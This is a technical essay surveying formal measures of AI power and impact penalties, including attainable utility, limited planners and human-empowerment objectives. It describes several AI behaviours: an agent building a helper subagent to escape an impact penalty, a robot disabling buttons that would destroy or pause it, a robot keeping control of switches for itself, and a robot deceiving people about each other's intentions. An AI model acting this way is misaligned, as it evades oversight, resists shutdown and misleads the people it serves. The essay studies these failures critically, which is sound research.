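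The formula measures what the first robot could do if it pursued the auxiliary goal, so the helper's abilities count only if the first robot could use them. If it could order the helper to the red button, its attainable utility for that goal would rise and it would be penalised. It can avoid the penalty by giving up some control and programming the helper not to take such orders.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's fuller account, explains that adding the helper's abilities to the measure is difficult because the designers would need to define a subagent in advance. A helper that can only walk straight ahead is hardly different from a rolling boulder, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south.

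Comparing longer stretches of time doesn't solve the problem either. The comparison assumes that the first robot follows a particular policy. The robot can program the helper to preserve the robot's ability to reach the red button as long as the robot follows that policy, and to act freely if it doesn't. Using the never-acted baseline restricts the helper somewhat more, but the helper can still take a route that would bring too large a penalty for the robot that built it.

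Armstrong found that a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but doesn't generally let it become weaker. He concluded that the problem undermines AUP more than it does Krakovna's method, which was meant to prevent the loss of options.

Turner had hoped that the own-goal version would avoid the problem, because an agent whose helper held down its ability to achieve its goal would be defeating its own purpose. Armstrong replied with a more careful plan. Suppose the agent can finish the helper in $N$ steps. If the helper is finished on time, it is programmed to hold the agent back for one step and then pursue the goal. If it is finished one step late, it pursues the goal at once. Continuing to build and pausing for a step therefore lead to the same expected reward. This removes the delay that produced the penalty of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, so the penalty is zero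 throughout construction. It stays zero once the helper is running, when the agent does nothing.

The same problem can arise without subagents. An agent that could stop itself from turning while it walked could pass right next to the red button without becoming more able to reach it. Any penalty based on what an agent could do later gives it a reason to restrict its later actions, if it loses less from the restriction than from the penalty. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove that reason.

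*Can we get impact measurement right?* says there is a decent chance that no simple, airtight formula exists. But it also suggests that one of the many ways to measure power might still work, since clever changes had dealt with earlier problems.

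## Measuring power by what a limited agent could do

The penalties that Turner and Armstrong discussed measure what an agent could do if it planned perfectly. In a June 2020 talk, given as TurnTrout, Turner described a case in which this assumption leads to a strange result. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some weird series of twitches that would incapacitate all of the soldiers just by being seen. An optimal policy for almost any goal would start with the twitches and then pursue the goal, so your average optimal value is still high, although nobody would call you powerful.

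One reader responded to the twitches with "What?", another said that epilepsy already shows something similar, and a third found the idea plausible but perhaps not probable. Turner and colleagues make the same point with an example that doesn't require speculation about brains: some policy has you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

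Belief-relative power already handles the lottery example, because the buyer doesn't know which ticket will win. It handles the soldiers example less well, because it assumes that an agent finds the best plan instantly. Even with a complete description of the soldiers' brains, a prisoner would have little hope of working out the right twitches before they fired.

### A weaker planner in the formula

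Turner's favourite solution was to replace the perfect planner with a procedure, $A$, of roughly human ability. It takes a history $h$ (everything the agent has seen and done so far) and a goal $R$, and it returns a policy. Power is then $A$'s average ability to achieve goals from that situation. With the same normalisation as POWER, and with $s$ as the state at the end of $h$, this gives

$$\text{POWER}_A(h) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[V_R^{A(h,R)}(s) - R(s)\Big].$$

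The only change is that $V_R^{A(h,R)}$, the value of the policy that $A$ returns, replaces the optimal value $V_R^*$.

Suppose the prisoner is either shot, which is one final outcome, or survives and can choose any of eight others. As in the locked room, each outcome's value is an independent uniform draw. A perfect planner can reach all nine outcomes, so the prisoner's POWER is 0.9. A procedure that would never find the twitches can reach only one, so $\text{POWER}_A$ is 0.5. If the procedure would find the option of pleading, and pleading worked one time in ten, $\text{POWER}_A$ would be 0.54.

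If an officer unexpectedly calls off the execution, $\text{POWER}_A$ rises to 0.9, while ordinary POWER was 0.9 all along. The same happens when someone else opens the door for a prisoner who could never have worked out how to open it.

This works only if the officer's decision is unlikely beforehand. The formula evaluates $A$'s policy with the true transition probabilities, so if the officer was always going to intervene at noon, a prisoner who waited would survive, and $\text{POWER}_A$ would be 0.9 from the start. Using a weaker planner keeps the measure from counting plans that the planner couldn't find, but the measure still counts outcomes that will happen anyway.

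### Two actions that nobody finds

Turner and colleagues published a similar definition, which Turner kept in his 2022 thesis. Their function, pol, takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns "the best policy which the agent knows about". The function has no separate input for the history, so they represent learning by replacing one pol with a better one.

Their example has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions and a start state with two exits. Half of the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon learn to reach three of the five final states, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. The table gives the power of three versions of the agent, assuming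 the agent is patient and rewards are independent and uniform.

| What the agent can do | Start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Can find everything except the two rare actions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Plans optimally | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The second agent seeks power by going left, where it can choose between two final states. For the optimal planner, going right is the power-seeking action. So limiting the planner can reverse the ranking of two actions as well as lower their measured power.

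In his interview on AXRP (2021), Turner concluded that an agent won't seek power if it knows how to bring about some outcomes but has no idea how to bring about the ones that involve gaining power. This is reassuring only while the agent's abilities stay the same. If the agent in the table discovered the rare actions, it would have a new reason to go right.

The first column also shows power rising from 0.50 to 0.83 while the agent stays in the same place. Belief-relative power already includes the benefit of what the agent expects to learn. In this measure, the policies that pol returns are fixed rules that leave out any later learning, so every improvement counts as a gain, even one the agent fully expected. A designer who penalised these gains would therefore penalise the agent for learning.

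### Why the gains come back

The earlier limit on gains in POWER holds because forcing a perfect planner to take some action $a$ can't improve its results. This isn't true of $A$, because $a$ may be an excellent move that $A$ would never have found.

A short calculation shows how large the gains can be. Let $L$ be the shortfall, the amount by which $\text{POWER}_A$ is lower than POWER in a given situation. It is never negative, since no procedure can do better than a perfect planner. For any step from $h$ to $h'$,

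$$\text{change in POWER}_A = \text{change in POWER} + L(h) - L(h').$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first term on the right is at most $1-\gamma$ on average, so any expected gain beyond that must come from a fall in the shortfall. This means the action has let $A$ achieve something that only a better planner could have achieved before.

The repair therefore works only while $A$ is clearly weaker than a perfect planner. If we measure each new generation of an AI system by its own planning ability, the gap between $A$ and a perfect planner shrinks as the systems improve, and so do the gains we can detect. To avoid this, we have to hold $A$ fixed while the systems change.

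TurnTrout also thought the procedure helps explain what power could mean in a universe where everyone has only one course of action. We can treat a person as running an algorithm that takes a goal as input, and ask how well the algorithm would do with other goals. This question makes sense even if the person was always going to do what they did.

### Objections from the audience

Daniel Filan, who was at the talk, questioned whether agents take a goal and a history as inputs, as the formula requires. A learning algorithm does, but a program that has finished training on an Atari game is the output of such an algorithm. Its neural network may contain a goal, and changing some bits might give it a different one, but there is no obvious place to insert a new goal.

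Turner agreed that this would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to take a real agent, extract its learning algorithm and feed it other goals. At that early stage, he regarded the procedure as a conceptual tool for understanding how people think about power. He later warned that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal, and repeated the warning in a note on an article by Stavrianos. This warning strengthens Filan's objection. An agent that takes its task as a written instruction, like the language model agents that Song and his co-authors tested, comes closer to the form the procedure requires, although an instruction isn't a reward function.

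Filan's objection is weaker if $A$ is a separate yardstick instead of a model of the agent, because a standard planning program can have a goal input even if the agent has none. But the result then measures how much a standard planner could do in the agent's position, and it would be the same however capable the agent itself is.

Ben Pace, another member of the audience, thought that a lot depended on the word "attainable". He didn't know how to define which solutions a human can find, and he saw the same problem for AI systems. At some point, plans for taking much more control of the world become attainable for an AI, and he didn't know how to identify that point.

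Turner suggested starting with an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, perhaps as measured by the Legg–Hutter metric, which scores a program by its performance across a wide range of environments. But this specifies only overall ability, so two programs with the same score could differ in whether they would find a particular escape plan.

He also proposed limiting how much history the procedure receives, or stopping its search after a certain time, but admitted that he had no clean answers yet. The choice of limit can greatly change the measured power. For the planner that was working out its door code from $7^{99}$, a few more seconds of arithmetic could raise it from 0.503 to 0.8, and the definition doesn't specify how many seconds to allow.

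Measured power depends on the goal distribution, as a listener with the forum name habryka pointed out, and using a weaker planner doesn't change that. Turner replied that in a world with finitely many states he could use the distribution that assumes least about the rewards, but he conceded that the equivalent for an infinite set of utility functions was unclear.

### An agent that predicts itself

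A commenter on the talk proposed using the agent itself as the limited planner. The usual penalty is based on how well a perfect maximiser would pursue various goals if it took the agent's place after an action. The commenter would base it instead on how well the agent expects it would pursue each goal itself.

The commenter's example is a button that makes whoever presses it omnipotent. Suppose the button is ten steps away, that it would raise the agent's average achievement from 0.5 to nearly 1, and that $\gamma = 0.99$. A perfect maximiser would walk to the button from wherever it started, so one step towards the button changes POWER by no more than about 0.01. An agent that expects to stay away from the button estimates its own power at 0.5. If it considers taking one step, it reasons that an agent willing to take one would take the rest, and its estimate jumps to nearly 1. The agent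 is then penalised for almost the whole gain at the first step, before it has done anything dangerous.

The commenter saw a gap, which they called "plausible deniability". If the first step towards the button is also the first step towards the agent's real goal, taking it doesn't commit the agent to going further. The agent might still expect the penalty to deter it later, so its estimate hardly changes. The own-goal penalty had the same problem with modest and ambitious plans that begin the same way.

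The proposal is also circular. What the agent would do depends on the penalty, and the penalty depends on what the agent expects it would do. Suppose that pressing the button would help with the agent's real goal. If the agent predicts that it would stop after one step, there is no penalty for that step, so the agent takes it. The same reasoning applies to each later step, and the agent ends up pressing the button, which makes the prediction false. If it predicts that it would go all the way, the penalty for the first step is too large and it stays where it is. Only this second prediction is never contradicted, and the agent never tests it because it doesn't take the first step.

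The commenter thought that a modal operator, a device from logic for separating what is true from what an agent expects or can prove, could resolve such paradoxes. Someone had suggested an earlier version of the idea in the comments on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which was to apply the penalty when calculating the baseline as well. Armstrong asked for equations or an example. The commenter answered that one could subtract the penalty from every goal "in a fixpointy way", meaning that one looks for a penalty that stays the same when used in its own calculation. Armstrong replied that he didn't understand this at all. Neither comment shows that such a penalty exists or is unique.

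The problem also arises outside measures of power. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment, notes that such an agent must use a model that fits inside the world it describes. The agent must also treat itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other. An agent that forecasts how it would pursue many hypothetical goals has to do all of this for each goal.

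### Borrowing weaker beliefs

A related fix still measures power by what a perfect planner could do, but replaces the agent's own beliefs with those of a reference observer who knows less.

Suppose the planner in the locked room knows the code and the reference observer doesn't. The observer can try one of a thousand possible codes, as in the earlier example, and can see whether the door is open.

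| Moment | Power by the planner's own beliefs | Power by the reference's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, door locked | 0.8 | 0.5003 |
| In the room, door open | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Settled on its favourite outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Opening the door now counts as a gain of about 0.3, even though nothing has surprised the planner. The gain also fits Turner's everyday sense of power as easily exploitable opportunities, since an ordinary person could use an open door but not a locked one whose code they don't know.

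Shah objected that measuring power against weaker beliefs leaves out the AI system's understanding of the world. Suppose a lever in the room looks like a light switch, and only the planner knows that it unlocks the door. When the planner pulls it, measured power stays at 0.5003, because the door is still locked according to the reference's beliefs. The more an AI system knows that people don't, the more of its actions will change its power without changing the measurement.

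We can meet part of the objection by dividing the work, much as Klassen and colleagues did for their kitchen robot. The reference's beliefs determine the plan, and the AI's beliefs determine what the plan would achieve. Let $\pi_R^{\text{ref}}$ be the plan that the reference would choose for goal $R$, let $b(w)$ be the probability that the AI gives to world $w$, and let $U_R(\pi,w)$ be the average reward per step, as before. The combined measure is

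$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_w b(w)\, U_R(\pi_R^{\text{ref}},w)\Big].$$

For the three quarters of goals that favour the hall, the reference would enter a guess and try the handle. After the planner pulls the lever, the handle turns even if the guess is wrong, so the combined measure rises to 0.8 and pulling the lever counts as a gain in power.

The combined measure also works better when the reference is mistaken. Suppose the reference is sure of a wrong code. Measured by its own beliefs, its power is already 0.8 and doesn't increase when the planner opens the door. The combined measure gives 0.5 before the planner opens the door, because the wrong code would jam the lock, and 0.8 afterwards. In Turner's formula, too, $A$ chooses the policy and the real world determines how well it does.

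Shah's objection still applies to the choice of plans. The AI may know many uses for what it has just acquired, but the measure counts only those the reference agent would think of.

### Who chooses the reference

The size of the gain depends on who the reference is. The table compares four possible references when the planner opens the door with its code.

| What the reference can do | Before | After | Gain |
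|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea that anything lies beyond the door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Knows about the hall but not the code | 0.5003 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Can pick this lock half the time, and otherwise jams it | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Knows the code | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

There is no gain for the most ignorant reference, which can't use the open door, or for the best informed one, which didn't need it open. A gain appears only if the reference couldn't do what the agent did but can take advantage of the result.

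An ordinary adult is a natural reference for doors and money, but a poor one for an AI system that works on computer security or biology, where a stolen encryption key or a virus sample may be useless to most people and very useful to a specialist. The designers have to choose a reference for each kind of power that matters, and each choice includes a judgement about which opportunities are worth watching. They also have to fix the reference themselves, because an agent that could influence the choice would do best under a penalty with a reference from one of the ends of the table.

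A gain in power can register as a loss under this measure. In Turner and colleagues' example, suppose that the agent has learned the two rare actions and the reference hasn't. When the agent goes right, its power, measured by what the reference could do, falls from 0.75 to 0.50, as if it had given up most of its options. But the agent can still choose among three final states, one more than if it had gone left. A penalty on increases alone wouldn't penalize the agent for this. A penalty on changes in both directions would, but it would penalize an agent that really had given up those options just as much.

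We could use several references, from novice to specialist, and take the largest gain measured with any of them. This would detect the gain from the opened door and probably from the stolen key, but it would still miss any gain that only the agent can use. Suppose the door to the hall is unlocked at first, and the agent fits a lock with a code only it knows. For every reference without the code, the agent's measured power falls from 0.8 to about 0.5. Measured by the agent's own beliefs, its power stays at 0.8 because it can still go everywhere it could before, even though nobody else can now get into the hall without its help.

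## Power when other agents are part of the world

When an agent locks everyone else out of the hall, a measure of power can capture their loss only if it represents them as agents with prospects of their own. Other agents also affect the planner's own power. Shah suggested that they are too hard to predict for the planner's beliefs to be perfectly calibrated. If so, they might surprise even a very good planner, and its measured power could change again.

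### An unpredictable guard

Suppose the planner can't open the door itself, but a guard will either unlock it this morning or seal it for good. The planner thinks there is a 30% chance that the guard will unlock it. The planner's belief-relative power is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.59$. As with the message about the code, the possible rise of 0.21 and fall of 0.09 cancel on average.

The planner can be surprised and still be calibrated. A forecaster whose "30%" events happen 30% of the time is calibrated, even if they never know which ones will happen. Shah's suggestion requires the planner to be miscalibrated. For example, if guards like this one actually unlock the door 60% of the time, planners in this position gain 0.09 on average.

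Such failures are plausible, because two agents of similar complexity can't each hold a complete model of the other. But a planner can be calibrated about a guard without a complete model, for instance by recording what guards do. The planner can also err in the opposite direction, and then its measured power falls on average. A planner that is sure it can talk the guard into opening the door already has a power of 0.8, so the agents that are best at controlling other people would show the smallest gains from doing so.

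### POWER as a best reply

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos extended POWER to *Bayesian games*, in which players have private information. Chance first assigns each player a *type*, which can determine the player's goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only their own type. The players then choose actions independently, and each player's reward depends on everyone's actions and that player's own type. A *strategy* specifies what a player does for each type they might have, and it may involve chance.

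Now fix everybody's strategies and call the whole collection $\sigma$. If player $i$ has type $t_i$ and takes action $a_i$, the reward they can expect is

$$f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i}) \,\big|\, t_i\big],$$

where $-i$ stands for all the other players. The player's POWER is the value of the best reply, averaged over the types the player might have:

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

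The player's own strategy doesn't appear on the right, because POWER measures what the player could do, not what they will do.

For example, suppose a prisoner can try the east door or the west door, and a guard can watch only one of them. The prisoner gets a reward of 1 for choosing the unwatched door, and otherwise the guard gets 1. The rewards always add up to 1, so this is a *constant-sum* game.

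| The guard watches | The prisoner tries | Prisoner's POWER | Guard's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, always | East, always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| East, 70% of the time | Either door, by coin toss | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Either door, by coin toss | Either door, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the guard catches the prisoner every time. The prisoner still has a POWER of 1, because going west would succeed.

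Stavrianos proves that if the rewards in a Bayesian game always add up to a constant $c$, then

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \;\geq\; c,$$

with equality exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that every player is already making a best reply for every type they might have. The proof is short. A player's best reply earns at least as much as their actual strategy, so the sum of the players' POWER is at least the sum of the rewards they actually expect, which is $c$. If anyone is making a mistake, their POWER includes what they would gain by correcting it, while the other players' POWER includes what they could gain by exploiting it.

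Stavrianos infers from this that gaining POWER tends to come at another player's expense, a principle called "power-scarcity". The theorem supports that only at equilibrium, where the sum can't change. Elsewhere, both players can gain or lose together, as the first and last rows show. The sum also doesn't always fall when a player does better. A guard who switches from always watching west to always watching east does much better against a prisoner who always goes east, but the prisoner's POWER remains 1. The prisoner's POWER falls only when the guard becomes harder to exploit.

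The result also depends on how much the players' interests conflict. If the guard wanted the prisoner to escape, the guard would get 1 whenever the prisoner did, and both could have a POWER of 1 at equilibrium. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a 2021 follow-up, treats constant-sum games and games with identical rewards as the two extremes of a more general relationship between alignment and scarcity.

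### Knowing what the others will do

A player's beliefs enter this definition through the expected reward $f_i$. Suppose the prisoner always tries the door where a friend is waiting, and the friend is equally likely to be at either door. A guard who knows only this has a POWER of 0.5. If the guard also gets a tip-off about the friend's location that is right 80% of the time, the guard's POWER is 0.8. The prisoner's strategy is the same in both cases, but the tip-off changes the probabilities the guard assigns to the prisoner's possible types.

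The definition lets the guard be unsure where the friend is, but not how the prisoner responds to the friend's position. Suppose the prisoner has started avoiding the friend's door and the guard doesn't know. The guard's POWER is still 0.8, because watching the door not named in the tip would work 80% of the time. But a guard who thinks the prisoner still uses the friend's door will watch the one named in the tip, expecting to succeed 80% of the time but succeeding only 20%.

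A commenter on Stavrianos's post objected that measuring power among several agents requires knowing not only what an agent can do but also what the others will do, which the commenter called a whole new complex problem. Assuming an equilibrium partly solves it, but a game can have several equilibria, and real players may not be playing any of them.

Turner first thought of power among several agents as the ability to achieve one's goals even when everyone else does their best to prevent it. This version requires no predictions about the others, and it would give the prisoner 0.5 in every row of the table. He decided it wasn't quite right. For instance, it would give the same 0.5 to a prisoner whose guard was asleep.

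This kind of POWER doesn't yet describe gaining power over time, because the players in these games move only once. Stavrianos planned to extend it to games with many moves.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, ran experiments with two agents that move many times. One represents a human and the other a powerful AI. They assumed that the AI learns so much faster that the human seems to stand still, and they built this assumption into the training:

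1. They drew pairs of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. They trained the human on each of its reward functions while the AI moved at random.
3. They froze the human's policies and trained the AI to do as well as possible against them.
4. They calculated each agent's POWER at every combination of positions, averaged over the pairs of reward functions.

The AI's POWER is therefore the value of its best reply. The human's POWER is only the value of its frozen policies, which it learned before the AI became competent. The human's POWER is thus closer to Turner's measure with a limited planner than to the original POWER.

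When the agents always had identical goals, they had identical POWER everywhere. When their goals were statistically independent, positions that gave one agent high POWER tended to give the other low POWER. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". On a 3-by-3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 for independent goals. When Harris and simonsdsuo mixed identical and independent goals in varying proportions, this correlation stayed negative until the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2.

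The larger experiments placed two agents with independent goals in a maze with 31 cells. In one version both agents could occupy the same cell, and in the other they couldn't, so one agent could block the other's way. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

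The ban on sharing cells made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's was low, when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from blocking the exit. The AI's advantage in these positions appeared rather abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

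Agents with statistically unrelated goals got in each other's way, even when they could walk through each other, because of how the experimenters drew the goals. As Harris notes, each agent had a separate random reward for every combination of both agents' positions, so each step by the AI gave the human a completely different set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither one's position would have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation would have been zero.

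The experiments therefore show how competition can arise between agents that care about the same features of the world in unrelated ways, but not how often real agents are in that position. The negative correlations describe how useful positions are to each agent, not how often one agent drove the other out. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and report that in early tests the AI's behaviour during the human's training affected the outcome fairly strongly.

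### A formula for human power

If an AI's gains can leave people with less power, a designer could measure that power directly and make it the AI's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes such an objective for an AI system, called the robot. The robot has a model of how the world works and how people behave, but no beliefs about what anyone wants. Each possible goal $g$ is a set of states, such as those in which the person is in the hall, and a person either reaches it or doesn't.

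For every goal, the robot first works out how the person would estimate their own options:

$$Q^m_h(s,g,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-h} \sim \mu_{-h}} \min_{a_r} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U_h(s',g) + \gamma_h V^m_h(s',g)\big].$$

Here $U_h$ is 1 if the new state fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise, and $\mu_{-h}$ is what person $h$ expects other people to do, which can include social norms. The minimum means that the person prepares for the worst action the robot hasn't promised to avoid. $V^m_h$ is the value the person expects, given how they choose.

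The robot then predicts the person's behaviour. With probability $\nu_h$ the person follows a habit, and otherwise they choose among actions in a way that favours those with higher $Q^m_h$. A parameter $\beta_h$ describes how strongly they favour them: at zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfect choice. Using this prediction and its own planned behaviour, the robot calculates $V^e_h(s,g)$, the probability that the person would actually reach the goal. The person's power, in bits, is

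$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V^e_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham set $\zeta = 2$, which rewards reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person with four possible goals, each achievable with probability one half, has 0 bits, because the squared probabilities sum to $4 \times 0.25 = 1$.

When the four outcomes are the goals of a perfectly rational person in the locked room, the formula gives 2 bits if the door is usable and 0 if it is sealed, just as empowerment does. With the key that works two times in three, it gives $\log_2(1 + 3 \times 4/9) = 1.22$ bits.

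The pessimism about the robot is meant to give it a reason to make promises, not to be realistic. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. The robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, because a rational person then gets whichever task they want, which is 1 bit of power. If the robot responded to the buttons but kept their meaning secret, the person would press one at random and succeed half the time, which is −1 bit. That is worse for the person than a robot that ignored the buttons and always did task A, which would leave them with 0 bits.

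### Adding up people and moments

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found in simulated grid environments that an assistant trained to increase its user's empowerment could significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards. Training it to increase both people's empowerment lessened the problem but reduced the user's reward somewhat.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that gives most weight to those who have least. Writing $X_h$ for the sum inside the logarithm, the robot's reward at each moment is

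$$U_r(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

With $\xi = 1$, the robot can never justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If one of them drops to 0 bits, their term alone is 1, so the total exceeds 1 no matter how much power the other gains.

The robot's long-term objective is the discounted sum of these rewards. An exponent $\eta$ above 1 discourages it from accepting a period of very little power in exchange for a period of great power. The robot chooses better actions more often but keeps some randomness instead of strictly maximising the objective. Heitzig and Potham hope this will limit the damage if the formula leaves out something important about power.

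This approach avoids the problem of the agent that foresees everything, because the robot tries to make people's power high and doesn't need to detect increases in it. If the robot is certain to unlock a door soon, the person's power is already high before it does so, since $V^e_h$ uses the robot's own plans. The objective still favors unlocking the door, because a robot that planned to leave it locked would get a lower total.

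### What the robot does

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a human from part of the map. Every open cell was a possible goal for the human. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the human's way, though it didn't know which cell the human wanted to reach. This shows that the objective can lead a robot to help in a simple case, but the test had one map, one simulated human, and no option that put helping in conflict with anything else.

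The robot's behavior in harder situations was worked out on paper. If people choose wrongly 10% of the time, a robot concerned with their immediate power asks for confirmation twice before obeying an order.

Other results are less comfortable because the robot sometimes prevents a person from pausing or destroying it. In one case, the person can reach an effective 100 goals with the robot's help, and at each step there is a 1% chance that they would pause the robot and a 1% chance that they would destroy it. The robot enables the pause button but disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If the person could do almost nothing without the robot, the robot disables both buttons.

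The robot may also become more powerful than the people it serves. Suppose it opens boxes of switches that each control some part of the world, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, because handing over useless ones would delay opening the next box. The formula measures only human power, so it doesn't count the robot's growing collection. A penalty like Turner's would at least target this kind of growth.

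### If the robot is wrong about people

The number $W_h$ depends on the robot's beliefs in two ways. The robot uses its model of the person to predict their choices, and its model of the world to predict the results of those choices. The person's own beliefs affect $W_h$ only through how the robot represents them.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of people, leading to "wishful thinking". Their result on menus shows how this could happen. If each of $k$ options fulfils a different goal, a person with rationality $\beta_h$ picks the one that fulfils their goal with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h} + k - 1)$. Adding options makes more goals possible but also makes mistakes more likely, and with $\zeta = 2$ the best number of options is about $e^{\beta_h} - 1$. The table applies this to a person whose true $\beta_h$ is 3.

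| $\beta_h$ in the robot's model | Options it offers | Power it calculates, in bits | Power the person has, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 19 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 147 | 5.22 | 1.10 |

Both mistakes leave the person with less than half the power they could have. The robot that overrates the person calculates the highest power, so a designer who looked only at this number would choose the worst model of people over the accurate one. The designer could detect the error by observing how often the person gets what they choose, but would need some evidence about what the person wants.

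Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the formula a firmer justification by proving that any measure of individual power that meets seven conditions must have the form $\log_2 \sum_g C^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ above 1, up to the choice of unit. $C$ is the probability of reaching a goal, discounted for delay, a form they chose for its simplicity. One of the conditions requires power to add up across two parts of the world that don't affect each other. They take a complete model of people's behaviour as given, rather than deriving that behaviour from habits and worst-case expectations as before. The proof therefore establishes how to combine the probabilities, but their accuracy still depends on that model. They leave tests of the approach to a companion paper.

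Even an accurate model wouldn't guarantee that the robot was honest. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe two people who each choose whether to cooperate. The table shows each person's chance of reaching their goal.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by choosing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If each correctly predicts the other, one defects and has a chance of 1, while the other cooperates and has a chance of 1/3. If the robot makes each of them falsely believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the sum the robot tries to minimize is 10 when their beliefs are correct and about 3.6 when they are false, so it deceives them both.

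Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether this is undesirable, since it increases people's total power. I think a designer should be more worried, because a robot with this objective has a reason to keep people's beliefs accurate only when accuracy helps them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between how people expect one another to behave and how they actually behave. The robot would have to estimate both from its own model, so the penalty would discourage only the deceptions it recognised.
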